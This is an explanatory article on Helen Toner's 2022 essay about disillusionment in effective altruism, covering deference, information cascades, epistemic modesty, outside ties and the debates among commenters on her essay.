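# Helen Toner's "Leaning into EA Disillusionment": enthusiasm, doubt and deference in effective altruism

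## What is EA disillusionment, and what does Toner argue about it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. *Lessons of Effective Altruism*, a review of books on the subject, places one of its two founding moments at Oxford, where philosophy graduate students William MacAskill and Toby Ord began researching cost-effectiveness. In 2009 Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Other supporters choose a career for the good they expect it to do, in fields such as global health, farm animal welfare, or reducing the risk that a pandemic or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through the charity evaluator GiveWell.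 Its public reputation now has more to do with AI. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom".

Helen Toner published "Leaning into EA Disillusionment" on 21 July 2022 on the EA Forum, the main site where EA members argue with one another in public. It drew 61 comments. By "EA disillusionment" she means a process in which someone joins EA, engages heavily and ends up with negative feelings about the movement. Toner explained in the comments that she wrote mostly for people already partway through this process, and added material for newcomers towards the end.

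Toner wrote the essay when EA was confident. In a later Forum post, Matt Reardon recalled 2022 as the year when EA's ascent "seemed unstoppable", with favourable press, big groups at top universities and a first candidate for Congress. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed that November, nearly four months after Toner wrote. Her complaints are therefore about how people in EA thought and treated newcomers while things were going well, not a reaction to the scandal.

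Toner came across EA as a student in Melbourne, and in a 2014 comment she drew on her experience organising EA Melbourne, a local group. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she described becoming the main person on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to EA, in 2016. After a period in China, she helped to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, in 2019. Open Philanthropy funded its launch with a grant of $55 million over five years. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment to its board on 8 September 2021, and she held both that seat and a director's post at CSET when the essay appeared. She left the board in November 2023, after it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to his return. CSET's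 biographical page, *Helen Toner*, now lists her as the centre's executive director. Her career had gone very well by EA's own standards by 2022, so it is hard to attribute her doubts to thwarted ambition.

### Infatuation, doubt and distancing

Toner divides the process into three phases, but warns that an individual's experience may not match them. She illustrates each phase with short first-person thoughts in quotation marks. When a reader asked where these came from, she said that some were her own feelings, some paraphrased what others had told her, some she had more or less made up from impressions and memories of conversations, and some came almost word for word from people who had reviewed the draft. The thoughts convey how the process feels to people in her circle, but they can't be treated as testimony.

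**Infatuation.** The person arrives either without a sense of purpose or overwhelmed by the world's problems and puzzled that so few others seem to care. Then they find thousands of people who share their concern, with books, professors and billionaire donors. One of Toner's sample thoughts is "Thank goodness, I've found my people, I'm home safe". They conclude that these people have worked things out, and that their own job is to go where the community thinks they can contribute most. Toner finds this reaction natural. A group that shares your priorities and has spent far more hours on their implications earns a lot of goodwill, even if you haven't checked all its conclusions and a few seem slightly off. But that goodwill also leads people to change careers, leave old friends and intellectual circles, and spend years recruiting others. The pull is stronger for those whom established members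 judge promising, because members tell them how clever they are, offer them high salaries and travel money, and quickly bring them into trusted company.

**Doubt.** Months or years later, the person starts to question points that never quite made sense. Some of the people they ask give poor answers, others say they believe the thing because high-status people do, and others admit that they have no idea. The person also meets some of the leaders whose rigour they had taken on trust, and finds them smart but less reliable than expected. The person now worries that "most of the wisdom I've absorbed was actually built on shallow foundations". Some people move on fairly fast. Others stay stuck between growing doubts and an urge to suppress them for the sake of doing good. Toner reports that at least one friend felt unable to think independently about these questions, because so much of that friend's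 career, social life and motivation depended on the answers.

During **distancing**, the person slowly and painfully accepts that EA cannot give them what they had hoped for. They may have wasted years of work, and they probably think that colleagues, friends and former mentors are misguided or even doing harm. EA now looks to them like a social club with its own status games, and newcomers' enthusiasm puts them off. They may not have anywhere better to go. In Toner's bleakest example, the person says "I no longer believe in what I'm doing" but finds no alternative convincing either. People often leave at this point, with an announcement or by fading out, and Toner allows that this may be the right decision for them.

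She found the causes hard to pin down because she thought they lay more in tone and social pressure than in anything EA's advocates explicitly claim. One cause is overconfidence. She argues that people in EA know very little about how to do good relative to the size and complexity of the world, and that newcomers feel pressure to accept the conclusions whole. Another is that claims with very different support get the same treatment. The claim that a donation against poverty goes further in a poor country is extremely well grounded. The claim that AI and biological threats are the biggest risks to humanity's survival is of a different sort, and the claim that "You, personally, should" take a particular job is different again. When a commenter suggested sorting claims into settled and unsettled, Toner objected that this would hardly help, since the evidence, arguments and intuitions behind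 each idea differ in kind as well as in strength. She caricatured the usual introduction to EA as "here are the 4 possibilities we've come up with, take your pick". She would rather start by observing that ways of helping differ a great deal in their effects, then discuss the income gap between countries, and only then offer the stranger conclusions as worth considering.

Toner gave examples from her own field. People from EA who wanted to work on AI policy often arrived attached to ideas she considered speculative, such as a sharp line between AI "capabilities" and AI "safety", or a fixation on when human-level AI would arrive. She thought many of these ideas were useful starting points, but she objected to members passing them on as the correct view.

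### Why the criticism goes unheard

Toner says the departures are bad for the people who leave and bad for a movement that loses talented contributors. The harm she considers most important is a further one, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Some able, independent-minded people give years to EA, often changing careers and building their social lives around it.
2. That experience makes them unusually likely to have serious and useful criticisms.
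3. The same experience leaves many of them despairing of how the community reasons, how its members treat each other and how it corrects its errors.
4. Putting still more time into setting out complicated criticisms for that community therefore looks like a poor use of effort, next to getting some distance and working out what to do next.
5. So they go quietly, and the people who remain do not learn of major problems that they could otherwise try to fix.

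The distinctive part of Toner's argument is that despair leads to silence. Someone who has concluded that a group handles criticism badly has little motive to offer any, so this fault discourages people from reporting it. In her interview with Clearer Thinking, Toner said that people at OpenAI with bad things to say about a powerful person kept quiet because they were afraid of what would happen to them. The people in her essay, by contrast, are mostly tired and no longer expect much, so protecting them from retaliation would do little to make them write. The argument also depends on how many such people there are and whether those who stay could make the same criticisms. Toner was thinking of three to five people when she wrote the essay.

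Toner agrees that EA members ask for criticism and are good at praising long, careful, step-by-step arguments about what EA might be getting wrong. But she argues that doubts usually begin as a sense that something is off, and that the treatment of newcomers tends to remove it. She doesn't object to explaining the standard answer to someone who asks, at a first meeting, why EA does not support giving money to homeless people. She is concerned about newcomers whose views don't quite fit the consensus. They may not yet have understood an argument, or they may have seen something that everyone else missed, and it is hard to tell which. In her account, they often meet a mixture of argument and social pressure that "sands the edges off their views". If she is right, the movement loses criticism both from newcomers, who drop their doubts before they have worked them out, and from veterans, who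 take their doubts with them when they leave.

### Why depth of commitment matters, and the middle position

Toner argues that the later phases are more painful for people who rebuilt more of their lives around EA in the first phase. Someone who has a job, friends, a worldview and a source of motivation outside the movement can treat the thought that EA is wrong about something important as an intellectual problem. If all of these depend on EA, the same thought puts all of them at risk at once, and Toner calls it "somewhere between painful and impossible" to contemplate. Deference, which means adopting a belief because others hold it, adds to the difficulty, and she advises readers to use it cautiously.

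Toner quotes with approval a friend who read the draft and described two effects on the community. Deeply committed members avoid questions that would make them doubt, so they share the same blind spots. When doubt does come, it can be so destabilising that they swing quickly to rejecting EA altogether. The friend distrusted both the belief that EA is the one true path and the complete contempt that can replace it, and wanted more people to think that EA has many great ideas but that its community is "misguided in a bunch of ways". Toner gives this as one of the aims of her essay. She wants people to go through a gentler version of the same process and come out willing to say what they have learned, rather than to avoid doubt or stay in EA no matter what.

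Toner calls herself "quasi-disillusioned" and offers herself as a partial example. She often agrees on substance with the disillusioned friends who prompted the essay, but is more inclined than they are to stay involved, though at a greater distance than before. She tentatively suggests that this is because she went through the phases relatively quickly and early, and came out somewhat detached but still interested. Her experience fits her theory, but it is a single case and she is judging it herself. Her temperament, or a career that soon took her among Washington policymakers, could explain it just as well.

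### The 2014 post and its revision

Toner had earlier written one of the best-known descriptions of the movement, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, posted in October 2014. It contrasted EA with feminism, secularism, Islamism and libertarianism, whose supporters each share an answer; libertarians, for instance, think government should play a small part in private life. People in EA, she wrote, share a question, roughly how a person can do as much good as possible with whatever they have to give. She concluded that they should avoid calling themselves "effective altruists", which sounds to a listener like a claim to have succeeded, and should treat their favoured causes as best guesses. They could also honestly tell anyone who preferred another cause that they wanted to be persuaded.

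Commenters pushed back at once, and two of them suggested that EA does answer the question of what to do with one's life, which is to do as much good as possible. Toner conceded that if this were EA's core idea, her whole post would be incorrect. But she denied that it was, because none of the introductions she had linked to mentioned what anyone "should" do. She added that she loved EA for being driven by "curiosity and compassion, not moralising". The later essay shows that her view changed largely on this point. By 2022 she was naming "You, personally, should" as a kind of message that people in EA had absorbed, sometimes without anyone stating it to them.

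Another commenter objected that the question comes with a method, which includes impartiality, humility and the use of evidence. Toner agreed that a rewrite should include these, and explained that she had wanted to change the feeling around EA, not to define it. The post was therefore partly an attempt to influence the movement. A later reviewer on the Forum praised it as an account of what the movement aspires to be, not necessarily of what it is.

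Toner said the same herself in 2022. She complains in her essay that EA "sells itself" as having very few intellectual assumptions when its ideas rest on a very specific set. In a footnote she admits she was "complicit" in that description, and says she now sees the 2014 post as "articulating an aspiration, not the reality of how EA works". Toner does not say so, but the slogan may have contributed to the problem she describes, since someone who joins to pursue an open question and then meets a list of approved answers has a particular reason to feel let down. The 2014 post left room for her later position, because she ended it by saying that she could imagine one day disagreeing with the people who identify with the EA movement, but could not imagine giving up the question.

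Others had disputed Toner's description well before she revised it. In *Effective altruism is an ideology, not (just) a question*, Fodor (2019) argued that members' shared beliefs and methods of analysis amount to an ideology, and that this helps explain why they favour some causes over others supported by similar arguments. In *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good* (December 2022), a writer who had spent a year in close contact with the movement reported mostly finding a community based around ideology, whose members often cited Toner's title and wished it were true. Olvera still used the older description in October 2026 to answer the movement's critics in government and the press, arguing that they were judging EA by its loudest minority.

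## Why does deferring to a group make later doubt harder?

Nobody can check every claim they act on, and Toner accepts that people need some deference to get through life. But she worries that newcomers to EA can see little of the support behind the claims they take on trust. If members state a guess in the same tone as a well-measured fact, someone who trusts them will be equally confident of both. When one of the guesses later looks weak, that person can't easily tell how many of their other beliefs are just as weak.

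### How claims and frames harden

Toner gives another example of a very well-grounded claim, besides the one about poverty: a person who cares about animal welfare should probably focus on farmed animals before pets, because there are so many more of them. This claim rests mostly on a count of animals. She contrasts well-grounded claims like these with the claim that humanity has a greater than 5% chance of going extinct this century. That estimate depends on judgements about an event that has never happened.

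The commenter who wanted to sort claims into settled and unsettled found the distinction hard to act on. To interest strangers in EA's firmest claims, the commenter said, you have to tell them they could have 100 times the impact if only they realised it, which makes you sound as if you have everything worked out. Adding later that other claims are unsettled may not undo that impression, because people remember the clear statement and forget the hedge. Toner replied that claims differ in the kind of support they have, so the remedy was "not just a matter of dialing up or down the hedging". If a speaker puts "probably" before both an extinction estimate and a piece of career advice, the listener can't tell from that word that the estimate rests on a long argument about technology, while the advice depends on facts about the listener that the adviser may not know. Her reply doesn't fully resolve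 the commenter's difficulty, though, because the introduction she prefers takes several sentences and a patient listener, and short, confident claims are easier to pass on.

Toner also worries about frames, the ways a group divides up a subject before anyone starts arguing about it. One of the three she lists is that your career options are direct work, building the EA community, or "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Another is that work on AI is either technical safety or governance. The last is that the most important AI safety work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These frames can come to seem self-evident. Someone who has accepted the list of careers can spend years arguing about which one to choose without asking who drew up the list or what is missing from it.

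Her footnote on AI policy shows the same pattern in her own field. Besides the sharp line between capabilities and safety and the fixation on dates for human-level AI, she mentions solutions that rely on "international cooperation" without saying what that would involve, and a tendency to set aside nearer-term concerns about fairness, social justice and power. She credits people associated with EA with some of the best criticism of these ideas. The footnote is a specialist's impression of the people she kept meeting, so it is good evidence that the pattern existed, but not of how common it was. Four years later, a member, hbesceli (2026), described something similar in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing that EA had become less interested in an open question and more interested in getting people to follow "established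 paths to impact".

Newcomers haven't yet learned these frames and could help loosen them, but Toner thinks argument and social pressure usually wear down their objections first. A commenter who had organised EA groups added two reasons why this happens easily. First, people often stop being persuaded long before they can explain why they disagree, and this is hard to admit in a community that values clear reasoning and can punish half-formed thoughts. Second, extending an existing argument takes less effort than starting a new one, so established ideas keep improving while their rivals may never reach a first draft. Toner pointed to a Forum post whose author had been reluctant to include her suspicion that AI mattered less than the consensus held. Another commenter observed that established members are often much less certain than newcomers would guess. If so, some newcomers are deferring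 to confidence that the people they trust don't have.

### Defer cautiously, not wholesale

Toner advises people to "defer cautiously, not wholesale". When people take a belief on trust, they should explicitly note to themselves that they are deferring to X, because of Y, even though they don't really understand the point. Noting the reason matters as much as noting the name, because if X turns out to have no special knowledge, or to have taken the idea from somebody else, they can re-examine only the beliefs this affects.

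Toner's one firm limit is that the label must never cover the big picture of what you are doing with your life and work. She says she knows too many people who got several years into a career before realising that they had never properly understood why they were in it. They usually found it very hard to stay motivated. They also struggled with everyday decisions about what to prioritise, because they had accepted a conclusion without the reasoning they needed to apply it.

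An invented example, not Toner's and not based on data about EA, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a group loses when people defer. Nine people have to answer a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and each person is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and vote, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one person judges and the other eight copy, the unanimous vote reflects only one person's opinion and is right only 70% of the time. An outsider would probably find nine votes to none more convincing than six to three, even though a six-to-three majority among independent judges is right about 93% of the time.

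Now suppose a newcomer is right 55% of the time. Adopting the majority's answer raises their accuracy to 90% if the group's members judged independently and to 70% if they copied, so following the group is the better choice either way. Toner's infatuated newcomer, who thinks deferring has a higher expected value than anything they could come up with alone, may be right that it makes them more accurate.

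If 27 such newcomers voted independently, their majority would be right 70% of the time, as often as the nine people who copied. If all 27 defer, the group gains nothing from their opinions, although each has made a sensible choice. Real newcomers have often read the same books and tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority would be right less often, but combining many weak opinions can still help the group.

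Economists have studied what happens when people choose one after another. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, described a cascade as a situation in which a person does best to follow those ahead, whatever their own information suggests. A later review, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, sets out a simple version:

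1. Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each can see the earlier choices but not the earlier hints.
2. Ann follows her hint, so Bob can infer what it was. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol should adopt even when her hint is unfavourable, since Ann's was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was.
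4. Carol's choice therefore reveals nothing about her hint. The next person is in exactly her position, and so is everyone after that.

If the hints are right 70% of the time, there is a 79% chance that Carol is already in a cascade. However many people follow, the queue ends up on the right answer only about 75% of the time. If people could see the hints as well as the choices, a long enough queue would almost certainly get it right. Newcomers to EA can see which careers and causes respected members have chosen, but they can't see as easily how sure those members are. One commenter who knew many leaders said that these leaders often felt they were still working things out, but did not say so in public. If leaders were more open about this, newcomers would have some of the missing information.

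### The case for deferring more

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) is the best defence of deference on the Forum, and it appeared almost five years before Toner's essay. Lewis argued that on virtually every question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one other person who is equally well placed to judge. Suppose that Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one of them. Adam is 80% confident that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider with no other information should settle on 60%, and Lewis argues that Adam should too, because the right level of confidence can't depend on which person he happens to be. The argument is stronger when more people have judged the question. If their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the expected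 error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. When others know far more than you, Lewis compares your judgement to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, and there is no point in averaging the two.

He also answers people who think they have a good reason to make an exception. Someone who says that economists are ideologically biased still has to show that amateurs are less biased. Someone with a powerful new argument can publish it and see whether informed people change their minds.

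Lewis's view is uncomfortable for the readers Toner had in mind, because it implies that a student's sense that something is off should change the student's beliefs very little. But Lewis recommends deferring to the best available experts, who may not be in EA. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he said that specialists in subjects such as animal consciousness and free will were usually unimpressed by the answers of the rationalist community, an online movement that overlaps with EA. Consistent modesty could therefore lead a newcomer away from EA's more unusual conclusions. It also fits Toner's advice to take seriously the expertise of people outside EA who do related work.

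Lewis concedes that modesty can distort the evidence it relies on. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's estimate of 80%, moves her own from 40% to 60%, and reports only the new figure. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, then averages the three figures and gets 60%. The average of their original estimates is about 53%, so Charlie has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times. Lewis also admits that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything new.

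His solution is to keep two figures, one for how things look to you and one for what you believe after allowing for other people's views. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, turned this into a set of habits. Your independent impression can take in other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. MichaelA recommends reporting that impression, labelling it as one, and acting on the belief that takes everything into account. MichaelA's own impression was that the risk of an unrecoverable dystopia deserved more priority than it was getting. Few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so he let their views influence his work while continuing to report his own. In the nine-person example, this would recover most of what copying loses. The eight could still act on the first person's answer, but if each also said what they would have answered alone, anyone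 could count those answers.

The habit is harder to keep up than it sounds. A commenter named Emrik thought that the two kinds of belief are difficult to keep separate for long because each influences the other. People could lose track of Toner's labels in the same way, forgetting that they once took an idea on trust. They may also be tempted not to form an impression at all. Someone commenting on Lewis's essay described an unpublished simulation in which members of a crowd took turns guessing a cow's weight, each combining a fresh look at the cow with the average guess so far. More deference made the crowd slower to reach the true weight. Yet as long as the average made up less than about 78% of everyone else's guesses, any individual could do better by just repeating it.

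Toner and MichaelA disagree most clearly about careers. He let his all-things-considered belief guide his career decisions, while she thinks nobody should take the overall direction of their life on trust. A commenter called xccf gave MichaelA two arguments for her side. You know your own view in more detail than a borrowed one, so you may act on someone else's conclusion and later find that it actually supported a different choice. You may also be more motivated by work whose purpose makes sense to you. MichaelA agreed with both points, which closely match the problems Toner had seen among her acquaintances. He still defended deferring on the grounds that people have different talents. If Alice and Bob are each much better suited to the problem the other thinks matters most, both may do more good by swapping. That is a good reason to take a particular job partly on trust, but Alice would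 still need to understand Bob's problem well enough to work on it for ten years. Toner's limit therefore seems right for a whole career but too strict for many smaller decisions.

### Ties and standing outside the group

Cascades explain how a community comes to share a belief based on very little evidence, but not why the belief is painful to question. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that, in the model, people in a cascade are close to indifferent between the two options, so a little new information can change their minds. Toner's friends had been able to see new information for some time and still found it hard to think about. She argues that this was because they had more at stake than the belief itself.

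Toner therefore advises people to keep up friendships, hobbies and other sources of meaning outside EA, and to look for new ones if they have just moved somewhere. These give people something to fall back on if they leave EA, but she puts more weight on how they make it safer to think critically about EA while still involved. She also says she much prefers working with people who know a broader set of perspectives over those whose reading and conversations seem limited to EA.

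Commenters differed on how many people need this advice. One worried about newcomers who arranged their lives so that they saw only other members, and wanted a social life outside EA to become the norm. Another, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that nearly all of their colleagues seemed to have active social lives not especially tied to the movement. A third saw some irony in the movement's leaders telling members how to depend on them less.

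A commenter with two years in EA described a different kind of protection. Some people save enough money to be able to leave a job they dislike. The commenter suggested that social standing and achievements nobody can ignore similarly let people in EA disagree with the dominant view and still get a hearing. A newcomer who needs a grant, a desk in a particular office or one person's good opinion lacks that protection. Toner said she loved the analogy. But it implies, discouragingly, that people can dissent most safely after years in the movement, by which time they may have lost the unfamiliar angle that made their objections useful. Friends and work outside EA protect people from the start and don't depend on its approval.

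Toner described something similar in two 2025 interviews about the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in EA, that she had been the only board member with strong professional roots outside the West Coast. People in Washington knew and valued her work, so losing her reputation in Silicon Valley would have harmed her less. She thought this had contributed a lot to the board's ability to make the decision, and that it helped explain why she had been able to speak about it more than the others. She was more guarded with Clearer Thinking, saying that her outside ties had given her "a little bit of insulation" but that the pressure had still reached her.

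In the same conversation she described the silence of a powerful person's critics at OpenAI as a collective action problem. As long as people expect that person to stay in power, each of them does better to keep quiet, so the criticism goes unheard even if many of them share it. She added that groups which prize consensus can appear to agree while their members still disagree, though she did not say this had happened on OpenAI's board. To an outsider this looks the same as a cascade, but people in a cascade sincerely go along with the others, while frightened people hide their disagreement. Keeping track of independent impressions helps with cascades but does little when people are afraid to speak, because they already know what they think.

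The interviews support the general point that belonging to a second professional community makes it easier to oppose the first. They are weaker evidence about ties outside EA, because Toner gained her standing in Washington through her work at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had paid to launch. The standing that protected her from Silicon Valley therefore came partly from EA money.

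## Should people lean into their doubts?

Toner uses "leaning into" a doubt to mean giving it time and attention before deciding whether it is right. She first asks readers to expect doubt. People who have given talks at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, or held prestigious jobs at EA organisations have been through disillusionment, so a newcomer who starts to feel it is in good company. She wants people to pursue a doubt even if they can't yet argue for it, by thinking it over, talking to friends and seeing whether it gets clearer. She expects that they will sometimes find a persuasive counter-argument but often won't, especially on a subject they know well. Her essay grew out of a couple of years of doing this, and she says she still couldn't put all of it into words perfectly.

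One commenter tried the method on the spot, listing things that had felt slightly off about EA and noting how sure they were of most of them. They were very sure, at least from their own experience, that a constant optimising mindset was bad for mental health. They were fairly sure that EA neglected established researchers on risk, and said this came from conversations with staff at a disaster-research institute in London and with scholars in Edinburgh. They called a resemblance to libertarian thinking "just a hunch". Labels like these help a reader decide which complaints to check first.

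Toner also tells readers that they don't have to accept or reject EA as a whole. They can keep the people they value, work on an EA cause in a non-EA way, apply EA's methods to some other cause, take a break, or leave. In *My EA Senescence*, a long-standing member says they still agree with the ideas and still donate, but find the community boring and much of the Forum too specialised to want to take part. One of Toner's commenters decided that the community was bad for them, though they didn't object to its principles. They stayed away for two or three years, lowered their expectations of what they could achieve, and then returned to the edges of the community.

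*You can just leave EA* criticizes partial membership. In it, a former member who left to work on PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of advanced AI, recalls long insisting that their own version of EA was how it should be. They later decided that by lending their name and work they had been "co-signing the bad stuff". How far this applies to others depends on what they still do. Someone who speaks at EA conferences gives the movement a good deal of support, whatever their reservations, while someone who donates privately to a malaria charity gives it very little.

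### Doubts that follow a person from group to group

Toner doesn't say when a person should stop pursuing a doubt, and a commenter called geoffrey thought her advice could harm people like him. Over a decade he had been drawn to social justice groups with an endless list of injustices, then to EA and its moral catastrophes, then to debates in academic economics where the standard of proof kept rising. Each time he became disillusioned and blamed something outside himself, such as virtue signalling, elitism or the people. He had found these reasons compelling and said they might all be partly true, but he concluded that he was the common factor, because the problems seemed ten times larger to him than the benefits. He decided to lean away from his doubts. He kept Toner's advice to anticipate doubt and maintain outside ties, but reversed her advice to look for EA's mistakes, because he needed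 to see more of the positive.

He suspected that EA attracts easily disillusioned people, and cited its love of criticism as evidence. A reader who agreed with him had described similar feelings to an acquaintance in his forties, who told her they sounded like "growing up" rather than a problem with EA.

A calculation with made-up numbers suggests how much someone can learn from a history like geoffrey's. Suppose that one person in five is prone to disillusionment and has a 90% chance of it in any group, while everyone else has a 30% chance. After one disillusionment, the probability that a person is prone is 43%, which is inconclusive. After three disillusionments in three groups, it is 87%. But geoffrey had picked demanding groups each time, and such groups may disillusion most people. If everyone else had a 60% chance of disillusionment in them, the same history would give only 46%, and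 it would be about as reasonable for him to blame his choice of groups.

Someone whose only experience is of EA has no such history to consult, but ties outside EA can help them check whether their disillusionment persists elsewhere, a use Toner doesn't mention. Through such ties, geoffrey found that his disillusionment continued outside EA. If the feeling lifts around people who have never heard of the movement, EA is more likely to be the cause. The test is rough, since someone exhausted by EA may be miserable everywhere for a while.

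The content of a doubt can also suggest where it comes from. Toner's doubter can name a point that several people failed to explain, and anyone else can ask about it. If a person's complaint changes whenever somebody answers it but the feeling stays, the feeling probably has another source. *Escaping the anxiety trap* describes one possible source, having impossible goals while believing it unacceptable to miss them, which fits the impostor syndrome and performance anxiety that geoffrey reported. It mainly recommends experimenting, because nobody can work out in advance what will help (golf stopped working for the writer, but salsa worked). *My Model Of EA Burnout* suggests that people can also mistake a value they adopted because it is useful, such as collaboration, for one that actually motivates them, such as comfort or novelty. They could then lose all motivation without learning anything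 about whether EA's claims are true.

A person who dwells on faults may still find real ones. Someone with geoffrey's temperament could write down a criticism, ask a steadier friend to judge it, and then stop going over it.

### The drowning child and the acrobat

The philosopher Amanda Askell added to Toner's advice that people are always in charge of how much of EA they accept. She said that a professional acrobat who gives a tenth of their income to effective charities has found a great way to be part of EA. If someone points out that the acrobat also has a computer science degree and could work on AI safety, "I know but I don't want to do that" is a fine reply. Claims in EA research about which actions do the most good need defending, but a personal choice isn't such a claim. She worried that members of such an intellectual community feel they must justify everything in its terms, and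 so let it into more of their lives than they are comfortable with.

Another commenter answered with a thought experiment that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in 1972. You pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, and you can wade in and save them, but you will muddy your clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that you must. Singer argued that this duty follows from a general principle that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. A donation can also save a life, and Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so a well-off person who keeps the money is in much the same position as someone who walks past the pond.

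The commenter imagined that person giving Askell's reply, that they knew they could have helped but didn't want to. The commenter thought it would be baffling for them to add that they didn't need to justify themselves to EA, because the duty comes from basic ethics, not from EA. The commenter agreed that people have limited willpower and should be kind to themselves, but thought that Askell's words, taken at face value, gave "carte blanche for not trying".

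A third commenter defended her, saying her examples were already fairly demanding. They would assume good intentions in someone who turned down AI safety work, but not in someone who left a child in a pond. The person who turned down the work, they said, had probably thought about it and didn't want to go through the reasons again, which can be draining when people keep asking.

The two cases also differ in how much the person gives up and how sure they can be of helping. The rescuer loses very little and can see that the rescue will work. The acrobat would give up a vocation for work they may be bad at, in a field where nobody can say how much one more recruit reduces the danger. A strict utilitarian could reply that when human survival is at stake, even a tiny chance of helping outweighs a career in the circus. But the same reasoning would equally justify further sacrifices, with no obvious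 limit.

Askell and her critic can both be right. People may owe reasons to those whom their choices affect without owing them to whoever asks at an EA event. A member who treats the community as the judge of whether they are a good person will feel guilty whenever they disagree with it, and if they finally reject it, they may also reject the duty to help strangers. Such a person would still have to answer Singer's drowning-child argument, but leaning into doubt could help them ask separately whether they have that duty and whether EA is right about how to meet it.

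Not everyone wants EA to demand less of people. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a member calls demandingness essential to EA and says it would have been foolish to join expecting an easy or pleasant time. Even if EA should be demanding, people have to pace themselves. In a comment on another post, Toner compared having an impact to an endurance hunt in which nobody knows the distance. Hunters must sometimes stop to read the tracks, and anyone who collapses may force teammates to abandon the chase to help.

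### Friends, organisations and ethics

One commenter offered "a much more boring cause" of disillusionment. Someone joins EA and makes a group of friends, but some of them get prestigious jobs, meet cooler people at work or become busy, and the others end up on the periphery. The commenter thought that this happens everywhere but that ordinary society has norms that soften it. Doubting EA's ideas doesn't help with this problem, because people could lose their friends this way even if the ideas were all correct. Friends outside EA would help, and so would more considerate employers. In other comments, geoffrey praised hiring managers who tell applicants roughly how many people will reach each stage, and one who told rejected candidates that many of them would have been hired instantly a few years earlier.

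Another commenter blamed the movement's structure, saying that a few people and organisations set its tone, that some of the major ones lack transparency, and that independent funding makes their prominence less dependent on ordinary members. The commenter was most critical of the lack of competition, because anyone who has a bad experience with one organisation feels powerless when the others are so closely tied to it. A doubter can notice these problems but can't create a rival organisation or make an existing one publish its reasoning. In 2026 hbesceli, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), made a similar point about the collapse of FTX. CEA had treated it largely as damage to a brand, but hbesceli thought people had some reason to lose trust in EA, and that regaining it depended on governance, transparency and accountability.

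A commenter called Charles_Guthmann, who thinks ethics is subjective, complained that EA presented itself as neutral but had settled on a few causes that rest on total utilitarianism. This is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Guthmann saw two consistent alternatives. EA could teach methods of reasoning and leave "better" undefined, or it could split into smaller movements, each with an agreed ethical framework, that traded with one another where their goals overlapped.

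One reply compared utilitarianism to a train that people can leave at any stop. Its writer donates monthly to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, because they care about the dignity that cash allows, even though they think the money could do perhaps ten times as much good elsewhere. They see a problem only when social pressure keeps people on the train to the end of the line. Another reply pointed out that people with different ethics can investigate the same factual questions and draw their own moral conclusions.

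Guthmann mostly accepted this for research but not for grants. Readers can apply their own values to a published estimate of what a programme achieves, but not to someone else's decision about who gets money. A commenter suggested that EA tentatively adopt welfarism, the view that what matters is how well lives go. Guthmann was fairly happy with the idea but asked who would decide, since the community has no voting system. Individuals can therefore settle this disagreement for their own donations and careers, but only funders can say which values guide their grants.

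### Separating debate from recruitment

The former group organiser who commented on Toner's essay thought that some EA groups had started to look like recruiting grounds for particular causes. The commenter suggested separating groups that discuss how to help others as much as possible from groups that act on the current best guesses. They thought discussion groups should be free to digress for hours when someone raises an intelligent objection. They also thought organisers should never repeat a claim they don't believe, and should encourage people to leave the community if they could do more good outside it.

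The way CEA funded groups shows why an organiser's good intentions may not be enough. While managing CEA's grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, hbesceli judged the groups mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to promising jobs. Organisers often gave members one-to-one careers advice, so their funding depended partly on what the people they advised chose to do. According to hbesceli, who now considers the arrangement a mistake, anyone would be wary of a university careers counsellor whose job depended on students entering specific careers. Only the funder can remove this incentive, even if students doubt the advice they get. The arrangement's actual effect is hard to measure.

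Students may also give in to pressure even when they notice it. In *University EA groups need fixing*, a student describes going from an EA conference to an exclusive retreat full of unfamiliar ideas. After each conversation, they knew they shouldn't change their mind much. But almost everyone said AI safety was the most important cause, and the student "couldn't help but be convinced".

*Question and answer based EA communities* proposes a more detailed split. Two communities would be built around questions, one about where to give and the other about which career to choose. Two more would be built around answers, one working on catastrophic risks from AI and the other on animal advocacy. Newcomers would then be less likely to join for one reason and be steered towards something else, and a group's purpose would be clear from its funding.

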